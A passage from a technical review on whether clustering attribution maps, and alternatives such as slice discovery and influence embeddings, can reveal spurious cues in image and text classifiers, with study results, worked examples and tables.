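Most of the maps therefore showed the planted cue, but the people who read them were less decisive. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw photographs, predictions and maps from one of three methods. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the model was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

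A cluster could have given these participants a count of the affected images, which they lacked. Adebayo and colleagues did not test whether a count would have changed the ratings. In the bird experiment, however, every bird had the same kind of background, so clustering would have had little to separate, even though almost any single map shows the cue.

In the same study, the maps did not reveal labelling errors. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of mislabelled images with maps of the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. If a wrong label hardly changes an image's map, scattered labelling errors are unlikely to form a cluster. The tigers that Dreyer and colleagues found in the "tiger cat" class differ because they resemble one another and would form a group whatever their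 label. Participants did reject the model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they mostly relied on its predictions.

### Confounders the reviewer does not know about

The participants in these experiments only had to notice an odd background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Their models classified hand X-rays into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

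They called a model faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the affected class, and sound if it moved fewer than 10%. With this insertion test, the researchers knew which models relied on the cue before they looked at any map. They compared maps from the two kinds of model, again with SSIM. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. The first figure in each cell is the range for three gradient-based methods, and the second is for guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals backwards.

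| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound model on images without the cue | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound model on images with the cue | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

The first row is encouraging for tags, since clustering should group tagged images if their maps all have relevance in the same place. For blur, the maps barely match the affected area. Blurred images could still form a cluster if blur distorted their maps in a similar way, because clustering compares the maps with one another, while this score compares each map with an ideal.

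The second row simulates a reviewer who sees only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn this reviewer. The result for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion, but the other similarities are weak on the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use, so the faulty model's maps did look different. That difference is of little use to a reviewer who has no sound model for comparison, and two sound models might differ as much. Clustering does not help on such images either. An auditor can avoid the problem by clustering the training images, because a model can learn a confounder only if the training data contain it.

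False alarms are harder to avoid. On tagged hand X-rays, the sound model's maps matched the ideal map of the tag with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the faulty model's scores. For the dog photographs, gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not rely on it (0.76) than when it did (0.71). Tagged images could therefore form a neat cluster even when the model is sound.

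In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible confounders. With or without the warning, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 among people who saw heatmaps and 4 among people who saw no explanation. Heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the confounder.

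According to the paper, a reader of single maps must open an image that contains the cue, explain the class that the cue indicates, and notice that the cue matters. Clustering all the training images class by class meets the first two conditions. It makes the third easier to meet by putting similar cases side by side, but a reviewer can still look at 30 blurred X-rays and see nothing unusual.

### A watermark that the model ignores

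In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to the method's best-known success, the tag on the horse photographs. They argue that Lapuschkin and colleagues observed separately that the map highlighted the tag and that the tag was more common in one class. These observations do not show that the map highlighted the tag *because* the model had learned to connect it with that class.

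One experiment used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the confounded set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the third set, none did. The network trained on confounded data had an AUROC of 0.92 on confounded test data but 0.79 on balanced test data. The network trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on every test set, so it had not used the watermark as a sign of the class.

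The researchers then explained every test photograph twice, with the watermark and without it. They used five methods, including two LRP rules, and calculated

RIW = (mean relevance per watermark pixel) / (mean relevance per pixel of the whole image),

ignoring the signs of the relevances. The ratio was around 2 when the watermark was there and around 1 when it was not, *for all three networks*. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most relevance of all. An edge-detection filter, which knows nothing about any model, produced similar maps.

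One cause is that LRP, in its basic form, multiplies each input value by a weight, so a bright pixel, stored as a high number, tends to receive more relevance than a dark one. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 and the weight 0.5, so it contributes 0.45. If the same photograph is stored with dark as 1 and bright as 0, the pixel becomes 0.1, and an equivalent model computes 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1, which is again 0.45. But the pixel itself now contributes −0.05, and the rest comes from a constant. When Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding and retrained their networks, the networks classified as well as before, but one LRP rule now gave the watermark less relevance than its surroundings. The other LRP rule, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their neural network, still gave it more.

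In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution methods produced the same maps whatever the parameters of the network's upper layers. These methods add up only positive contributions as they work backward through the network, as does the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. Maps that do not depend on the upper layers cannot show what those layers do with a watermark.

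Clustering might make this worse. Clark and colleagues looked for the pattern that accounts for the most variation among the maps of all 1,440 watermarked test images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every method and training set. They did not run a clustering algorithm, but a spectral embedding would probably pick up such a strong pattern and separate watermarked photographs from the rest, even for a network that ignores the watermark.

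This result has limits. The 2% to 3% is a share of all the variation, most of which comes from whether the photographs have the watermark. Training accounts for roughly a tenth of the remaining variation with the LRP rules. Ignoring signs also discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, which SpRAy normally keeps. The horse photographs also count against the idea that conspicuous marks alone produce the clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained two models on the same tagged photographs, and the Fisher vector classifier's maps formed tag clusters but the neural network's did not. The comparison is imperfect because LRP works differently in the two models.

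### A feature that helps without predicting the label

Some features receive relevance because the model really does use them, although they say nothing about the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features:

*x*₁ = *z* + *η* and *x*₂ = *η*.

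Here *z* is the label, either 1 or −1, and *η* is a disturbance unrelated to it. For example, *x*₁ could be the brightness of an animal's coat, which depends on the species and the lighting, and *x*₂ the brightness of the wall behind it, which depends only on the lighting. The wall's brightness alone does not help identify the species, but a model with the weights 1 and −1 computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z* and is always right. If a flash adds 3 to both values, the contributions are as follows.

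| Label | Flash | Coat | Wall | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | on | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| −1 | off | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | on | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Within each class, the maps fall into two perfectly tight clusters, one for each flash setting. An expert would see that the model uses the wall in one of them and might well call the wall a confounder. Without the wall, a model would have only the coat values, 1 and 4 for one species and −1 and 2 for the other, and no cut-off classifies more than 75% of them correctly. Correcting the model to ignore the wall would therefore make it less accurate, even though the clusters and the wall's relevance are real.

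The problem also occurs when the noise cancels only partly. If the noise in the two features has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear model gives the second feature −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the first. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the uninformative feature's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one's.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LRP, gradients, Shapley values and LIME among the methods that assign relevance to such features. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that rise. They conclude that an auditor cannot reliably use these methods to determine whether a highlighted feature is a confounder.

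Part of the disagreement is about what a score should mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. LRP is meant to measure influence on the decision, and its map of the wall is correct by that standard. But the expert would be mistaken to conclude from the map that the model treats the wall as a sign of the species.

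An auditor can guard against this by counting how often the suspected cue occurs in each class of the training data, as with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. The count would show that the flash is equally common for both species. For a linear model, the Pattern method similarly measures the covariance of each feature with the output, which is zero for the wall. But a count can also mislead. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that features may matter only in combination. If photographs of one class always had exactly one of two marks, and those of the other class had both or neither, each mark could be equally common in both classes, but the two together would still identify the class.

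### Which objections the replies answer

Clustering relevance at hidden layers helps most with cues that have no region of their own, such as blur or the background brightness in the Squares dataset. It could also reduce false alarms from suppressors. If a neuron in the flash example computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, its relevance is the same with and without the flash, and the two clusters merge. This works only above the layer where the network does the subtraction. It is not known whether conspicuous marks also attract relevance at hidden layers, since Clark and colleagues measured this effect only at the input.

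Insertion and removal tests check for false alarms more directly. If a model ignores a watermark, pasting it onto photographs does not change the predictions, however bright the mark looks in the heatmap. The horse finding passed this test, since pasting the tag onto a car changed the prediction to "horse".

Removal tests can mislead when the suspected feature is a suppressor. Removing the wall's value from a flash photograph changes the output from −1 to 2, which would seem to confirm the suspicion. Wilming and colleagues show that the usual tests of this kind, which delete or shuffle one feature, all have this weakness. Retaking the photograph without the flash changes the values of both the coat and the wall but not the output. The edit therefore has to reproduce everything the cue does to the image. Pasting a translucent watermark comes close, since it alters the animal and the background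 together. Any such test can only check a cue that someone already suspects.

Another reply comes from Delzer and Bender, who found that clear heatmaps do not guarantee good clusters and that poor-looking ones can still produce them. This answers the complaint that noisy or blurry maps are useless for clustering. It does not answer Clark and colleagues, because the output of an edge filter can also form neat clusters. Neither a neat cluster nor an ugly heatmap proves whether the attributions are right.

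A fairly easy control is to cluster the photographs themselves, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did for the horses, or edge-filtered versions of them. If a suspicious group also appears in these clusters, it may come from the images rather than the model.

### Why an audit without findings proves little

Clustering can miss a confounder even when the model depends on it almost completely, as happened with the models that Delzer and Bender trained. A lower worst-group accuracy means that the model fails more often on images where the confounder points to the wrong class.

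| Dataset | Worst group accuracy | Classes with usable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | none |
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | both |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | both, with many errors |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | cancerous only |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | both |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | none |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | none |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | both |
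| Follicles | 48.1% | both |

Clustering the explanations of the model with the worst result, 1.0%, gave no usable groups, even though the researchers knew that the cue was a watermark and where to find it. A much milder fault in the follicle data did produce groups. In the coloured-digit experiment, the separability score similarly stayed near zero for a model that used the colour. How heavily a model depends on a cue is evidently a poor guide to whether the cue will show up in the clusters.

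How much an empty result should reassure an auditor depends on two rates. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious fault. Let *d* be the chance that the audit turns up a suspicious cluster if there is a fault, and *a* the chance that it turns one up if there is none. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

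Delzer and Bender found at least some usable groups in six of nine datasets, so the detection rate *d* might be two thirds for people who know the confounder. If the prior probability of a fault *p* is 50% and the false-alarm rate *a* is 20%, an empty result then lowers the probability of a fault to 29%. But an auditor usually does not know the confounder, and if that reduces *d* to 20%, an empty result leaves the probability at 50%. Nobody has measured either rate for realistic audits, and both surely vary with the kind of cue. Finding no cluster is mildly reassuring if the cue would be a fixed, conspicuous tag on a fifth of the photographs, but it is hardly evidence against blur, a subtle colour cast or a cue in every image of a class.

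## Grouping by mistakes, image content or training influence instead

An auditor who has correctly labelled data can also start from the model's wrong answers. Researchers call this slice discovery. A slice is a group of inputs that share some attribute, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain. The aim is to find slices that a person can understand and where the model does badly. In this literature, "systematic error" covers any such slice, whether the model relied on a wrong cue or never learned the case.

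### Regions with many mistakes

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, start from the observation that similar inputs tend to have similar activations in a network's last hidden layer. Their method takes these activations and the loss for each input, which is high when the model gave the true label a low probability. It then searches for a region where the average loss is high. An input with activations *x*ᵢ gets the weight

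*k*ᵢ = max(1 − *c*‖*x*ᵢ − *m*‖², 0),

where *m* is the centre of the "spotlight" and *c* determines how quickly the weight falls. With *c* = 0.25, the weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and 0 from a distance of 2 onwards. The method adjusts *m* and *c* to maximise the weighted average loss, but the weights must add up to a minimum total, so it can't just pick out one or two terrible predictions. For the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, this minimum was 1,000. The result is a ranking of inputs that a person has to interpret. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

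For a network that predicts gender from face photographs, the first three spotlights showed mainly profile views, young children, and shadowed or partly hidden faces. The photographs with the highest losses had no common theme. For a model that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the first spotlight showed reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English text. Reading the reviews with the worst predictions would not have revealed this, because almost all of them had star ratings that contradicted their text.

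Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group images by content and type of mistake together. Domino needs the images, their true labels and the model's predictions, but no access to the model's interior. A separate model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, turns each image into an embedding *z*, a list of numbers that describes its content. Domino then assumes that the data consist of several slices. The probability that an image with label *y* and prediction *ŷ* belongs to slice *j* is proportional to

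*P*(*j*) · *P*(*z* | *j*) · [*P*(*y* | *j*) · *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)]^γ,

where γ determines how much the label and prediction count relative to the content. Suppose a bird detector wrongly reports a bird in a photograph of an empty sky, and two equally large slices match the photograph's content equally well. In both, 90% of the images have the label "no bird", but the model predicts "bird" for 80% of the first slice and 5% of the second. With γ = 1, the photograph is 16 times as likely to belong to the first. Domino finally compares the average embedding of each slice with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the best match as a description.

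To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known slices in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare, some had many wrong labels, and some lacked a feature that usually goes with the class. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

The slices that lack the usual feature are the closest to Clever Hans errors. Domino's grouping step did worse on them than a baseline that only sorts images by true label and prediction. This makes sense because, if a model detects collapsed lungs by the chest drain, most of the cases it misses will be patients without a drain, so the group "collapsed lung, predicted healthy" is already close to the slice. The audited network's own activations were nearly as useful as CLIP embeddings for these slices, but clearly worse for the others.

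Other methods describe the images before searching for mistakes. *HiBug2* (2025) generates tags for the images and then searches for combinations of tags where the model makes many errors. This makes the groups easy to understand, but the search can find only what the tags describe. Descriptions from a second model may also miss the cause of the error. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Domino's explanation for a group of misclassified women was "man".

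### Mistakes with the same origin in the training data

Two similar images can be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group test examples by how they depend on the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test example *z* would change if someone removed a training example *z*′ and retrained the model:

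*I*(*z*′, *z*) = *g*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and *H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A test example's influence explanation consists of the influences of all the training examples on it. Wang and colleagues call a slice coherent if its members have similar influence explanations, which is how they define being "wrong for the same reason".

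With 50,000 training images, each explanation would have 50,000 entries. The method therefore approximates *H*⁻¹ by *MΛ*⁻¹*M*ᵀ, where *Λ* is a small diagonal matrix, and defines the influence embedding as

*e*(*z*) = *Λ*^(−1/2) *M*ᵀ *g*(*z*).

This list usually has only 100 entries. Multiplying the embeddings of a training example and a test example entry by entry and adding up the products gives the approximate influence of one on the other. If two test examples have nearly the same embedding, every training example must therefore influence them in nearly the same way. The full procedure has four steps:

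1. Approximate *H*⁻¹ from a sample of the training data.
2. Compute the influence embedding of every test example.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means. Alternatively, keep splitting them until a group falls below a chosen accuracy, and stop when the groups become too small.
4. For each bad group, list its "opponents", the training examples whose removal should reduce the group's loss the most.

The formula is easier to understand if the gradient covers only the last layer. The similarity of two gradients is then

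*g*(*z*)·*g*(*z*′) = [(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′)] × (*x*·*x*′),

where *y* marks the true class with a 1 and the others with 0, *p* contains the predicted probabilities, and *x* contains the activations that enter the last layer. Suppose there are two classes. If the model gives the true class a probability of only 10%, *y* − *p* is (0.9, −0.9). The first factor is 1.62 for two such mistakes of the same kind, −1.62 for two of opposite kinds, and only 0.02 for two correct predictions made with 90% confidence. Mistakes of the same kind on similar images therefore tend to end up together, while confident correct predictions have embeddings close to zero.

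Wang and colleagues tested the method on the cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues built. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the true one. Influence embeddings beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. For photographs, their precision was 0.65 against Domino's 0.40 on rare slices, and 0.55 against 0.45 on slices that lacked the usual feature. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, the method found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the next best method, but its false discovery rate was higher (0.15 against 0.07).

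The opponents can explain why a group contains seemingly unrelated images. In one ImageNet slice, the model misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. All the opponents that Wang and colleagues show for this slice contain a clock hand, which the model apparently confuses with a thin snake.

In another experiment, modelled on the bone-age study described earlier, they added a tag, stripes or blur to every training X-ray of one class and left the test images unchanged. For all three cues, the worst slice consisted of test images from that class, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue. Examining the opponents helps where attribution maps of the test images may not, since those images lack the cue. Similarly, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), Grad-CAM did not reveal a planted patch when applied to a misclassified test image without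 it, but tracing the model's behaviour back to pixels in the training images did.

However, the opponents do not identify the blur as the cue, and the user still has to notice it. Because every training image of the affected class was blurred, the 80% also just means that most opponents came from that class.

### Testing a link that the user proposes

ESCAPE (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive program that relies more on the user's judgement. The paper distinguishes two ways in which training data can mislead a model. If most dogs in the data stand on grass, the model may mistake a cat on grass for a dog. If the data contain no black cats, the model may fail on them because it never learned that cats can be black.

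The user looks for classes with many mistakes, especially confident ones, and then compares kinds of confusion side by side. If grass keeps appearing behind cats that the model misclassified as dogs, the user selects image segments that show grass and defines them as a concept. ESCAPE then measures how strongly the concept is associated with each class and how far it accounts for the misclassifications. Ahn and colleagues call the second measure "attribution", but it applies to a concept and a set of mistakes, not to the pixels of one image.

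If both links are strong, the user can have the program remove the concept's direction from the representations of the training images most associated with it, and check whether the link weakens. The program takes a labelled dataset and a trained model, and produces a tested hypothesis rather than a set of clusters. Its main limitation is that the user has to think of the concept. The program helps by showing the mistakes, but the user can still miss a cue that looks unremarkable or causes no mistakes. An auditor could also take the concept from a cluster of attribution maps and check it with the two measures.

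### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

Suppose the model correctly classifies all 100 validation images in a class, recognising 80 by the object and 20 by a watermark.

Sorting these images by label and prediction puts all 100 in one group. The version of influence embeddings that selects groups with low accuracy finds none. In Domino's formula, the label and prediction are the same for every image, so only the content can separate them. CLIP may well distinguish the watermarked images, but it would do so even if the model ignored the watermark. The Spotlight could even select the images without the watermark. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99.9% for watermarked images and 95% for the rest, the losses are about 0.001 and 0.051, so the average loss is highest among the 80 images that the model correctly recognises by the object.

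Clustering attributions can separate the 20 watermarked images, as it did the tagged horse photographs. But suppose 50 of the other images show the object from the front and 30 from the side, and the model relies on different parts of it in each view. The auditor then gets three clusters, each with 100% accuracy. The maps don't show that the cluster of 20 is the faulty one, so an expert has to decide. A slice with 30% accuracy, by contrast, is clearly a problem even before anyone knows the cause.

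A slice can form only if the data contain enough images on which the watermark causes a mistake, and data with the same bias as the training set contain few. In the breast cancer validation set described earlier, the network made only two mistakes. The training set usually doesn't help either. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* that networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few remaining mistakes are a poor guide to how they will do on new data. Delzer and Bender also note that a network can overfit the few exceptions in its training data and still rely on the confounder everywhere else. Wang and colleagues list the need for validation data with the relevant kind of error as a major limitation of their method.

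Starting from mistakes has an advantage when a cue misleads the model only in combination with other cues. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues found that a network correctly classified about 80% of the land birds in front of water, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. For one group of misclassified land birds, the network had also predicted "medium size", a feature that belongs to water birds in about 94% of cases. Clustering attributions might have shown only that the network uses backgrounds.

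The Spanish reviews reveal a different kind of failure, a gap in what the model learned, and the model's attributions for them need not form a distinct cluster. An auditor who has labels can combine the two approaches by calculating the accuracy of each attribution cluster. Low accuracy would be a reason to inspect a cluster first, but high accuracy would not show that the model's reasoning is sound.

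### Comparisons on known errors

Two comparisons from 2025 and 2026 run several slice discovery methods on the same known errors, but neither includes attribution clustering.

MCSD, proposed by Yu and colleagues, links each image to its nearest neighbours, much as SpRAy links attribution maps. It then looks for a set of images with high losses and many links among them. On slices that lacked the usual feature, its precision at 10 was 47%, compared with 36% for Domino, 32% for the Spotlight and 26% for PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot groups images using a two-dimensional version of the network's activations together with its confidence. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. For this kind of slice, Wang and colleagues report a precision between 45% and 60% for Domino, depending on the type of data.

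Konforti and colleagues used four datasets with known weaknesses. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (cats and dogs indoors and outdoors) contain photographs. In the fourth, MNIST-Sum, a network adds two handwritten digits. The table shows precision at 10 for an ordinary neural network. GEORGE clusters the network's activations separately for each class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
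|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The Spotlight's result on Waterbirds fits a warning from d'Eon and colleagues. If a network recognises birds by their background, its activations may describe mainly the background, so no region of the activation space isolates one type of bird. But the Spotlight did poorly on all four datasets, and Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because a high loss does not distinguish one kind of failure from another.

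A group's top ten images can score well even when the group as a whole is unusable. On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten images belonged to the true slice, but only 5% of the full group did. Someone who judged the group by its top images and gave every member the same label would get most of the labels wrong.

CB-SLICE itself scored between 0.78 and 1.00. It clusters the concept scores of misclassified images, so it works only with networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the class from them. The list of concepts included the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum, so the planted cues already had names. Finding them is much easier than finding a cue that nobody has thought of. *GH-ESD* (2025) also objects that such benchmarks mostly use simplified spurious correlations in whole-image classification.

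An older paper, *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024), is the closest test of attributions against activations. It clusters LRP maps as SpRAy does and uses the clusters directly as group labels, without an expert. It then retrains the last layer on balanced groups with DFR. The table compares worst-group accuracy using groups from GEORGE, groups from ExMap and the true groups.

| Dataset and confounder | Uncorrected | GEORGE | ExMap | True groups |
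|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 76.8 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| CelebA, gender | 41.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Digits, colour | 39.6 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Cars, background | 55.6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Cars, nearby object | 50.8 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 84.7 |

Clustering attributions worked better every time, but only by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The retraining method mattered far more. With Group DRO instead of DFR, the groups from GEORGE gave only 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. The advantage of attributions was much larger when the car photographs had both confounders, background and object. On cars where both were unusual, accuracy was 69.0 points below average before correction, 63.4 points below with GEORGE and 30.7 points below with ExMap.

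These results are much better than one would expect from the label accuracy that Delzer and Bender measured for SpRAy. One likely reason is that Chakraborty and colleagues clustered validation images. Konforti and colleagues note that the official validation set of Waterbirds does not have the bias of the training set. The minority groups in the validation set are large enough to form clusters. Balancing the groups also doesn't require deciding which cluster is faulty, so separating a few harmless strategies may do little damage. Delzer and Bender write that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for obtaining group labels except manual annotation. GEORGE does produce such labels, and judging by the table, they can be nearly as useful, at least in this easier setting.

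*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) includes GEORGE and ExMap in a comparison on Waterbirds, CelebA, skin lesions and handwritten digits. But it pairs GEORGE with Group DRO and ExMap with last-layer retraining, and takes some numbers from the original papers. A difference between their results could therefore come from the training methods rather than the groups.

Pahde and colleagues did test attribution clustering on known confounders in 2025, but they compared it with methods that group neurons, not with methods that start from mistakes. One of the neuron-grouping methods, DORA, generates an image that strongly activates each neuron and groups neurons by how the others respond to it. In the melanoma network, DORA revealed neurons for rulers and white hair. In the chest X-rays, grouping neurons by their relevance did not clearly show the added brightness, but SpRAy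 detected it easily. The researchers again judged the plots by eye, so the comparison shows that the methods can complement one another but not how often each would succeed in a real audit.

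## Applying the method to language models

Researchers developed attribution clustering mainly on images, and attributions for text are harder to put into a common format. An auditor can fit any photograph to a 20 by 20 grid, but texts differ in length, and the fifth word of one text doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another. A model that writes an answer also produces many outputs, each with its own attribution.

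### Putting texts into a common format

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution gives each token a score. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values for that text, so each text's scores add up to one. This puts the scores on a common scale, but a text with more tokens still has more scores.

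One solution is to add up the scores for each word. If *a*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, the share of the word *w* in a text is

*T*(*w*) = Σⱼ |*a*ⱼ| / Σₖ |*a*ₖ|,

where *j* runs over the places where *w* occurs and *k* over the whole text. Every text then has one number for each word in the vocabulary, and most of these numbers are zero. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages would count as the same feature wherever it appeared, so this format avoids the problem of moving cues.

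The shares still depend on text length. Suppose a cue has a score of 5 and every other word has a score of 0.1. The cue's share is 83% in a text with ten other words but 9% in a text with 500. The cosine similarity of the two texts is still 0.91, even if they have no other word in common, because the many small scores have little effect on it. Cosine distance is therefore better than Euclidean distance here.

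Word totals also lose information. They treat "film" and "movie" as unrelated, and absolute values hide whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Some shortcuts involve more than single words. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may rely on how many words the two share.

Attributions to internal features can help with clustering, because a model has the same features for every text. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes a news classifier in which one article activated two features related to sport, but the pattern "(AFP) AFP", from the name of a news agency, strongly activated a feature linked to world news. An auditor could group articles by such features and then use the token scores to see which words activated each feature.

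### Choosing which output to explain

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The word "black" in the prompt helps explain "noir", but so do the three French words before it. The attribution map therefore depends on whether the auditor allows attribution to the model's own earlier words.

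Nguyen measured how attribution was divided among tokens on 120 factual questions with short answers. On average, the earlier answer tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the general instructions 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially a marker at the start of the text that carries no content. When Nguyen held the earlier answer tokens fixed and explained only the prompt's influence, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. These figures come from one model and one attribution method, so the shares may differ for others.

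Before clustering, the auditor has to choose the same part of the output to explain for every text. If some attributions explain the first token of an answer and others the tenth, the clusters may just separate early tokens from late ones.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, apply the same rule to every wrong answer. They look for the first token at which the answer goes wrong, then use a variant of LRP to explain why that token scored higher than an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They exclude formatting tokens when they scale the scores. Only about 196 of 926 failures on four benchmarks met the rule's requirements.

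The researchers sorted these cases by hand instead of clustering them. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any. In many of the mathematics problems, the attributions did not explain the mistake. Clustering could speed up the sorting, but it would not help with the four fifths of failures that had no clear turning point or no suitable alternative token.

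Tan and colleagues also added up the relevance separately for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. This gives three numbers that can be compared across texts of any length, but it cannot show which word caused a problem.

### False clusters from the attribution method

Some attribution methods favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model has learned. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured this by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. The models had nothing to learn, so the token with the highest attribution score should have appeared equally often at every position.

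The researchers tested six attribution methods and trained each model ten times from different random starting points. The table shows how far the results were from an unbiased distribution, averaged over the six methods. A value of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

| Content of the sequences | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
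| Commas and full stops | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Many different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The simple gradient method had the strongest position bias in most cases. With ModernBERT and sequences of commas and full stops, its bias was 0.66, and it strongly favoured the first token. Some of this bias may come from the models, since a network that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to one position than another. But the methods also disagreed about the same networks, so at least some of the methods must have added bias of their own.

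The effect was weaker in models that had learned a real task. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise statements about causes, using groups of three sentences in all six possible orders. Both were almost always right. BERT's attributions slightly favoured the last sentence, and ModernBERT's were more even overall.

Even a harmless-looking bias in the attribution method could create false clusters, for example if the method always gives 60% of the attribution to the first word of a review and 40% to the word the model relies on.

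| Review | First word (60%) | Word the model relies on (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | The | dull |
| B | The | great |
| C | I | dull |

When the scores are totalled by word, the cosine similarity is 0.69 between A and B but only 0.31 between A and C. The clusters would therefore group reviews by their first word, and an expert might conclude that the model relies on "The". If the auditor compared the scores by position, the preference for the first word would add the same amount to every review and have little effect on the clusters. A preference for full stops could similarly group texts by their punctuation.

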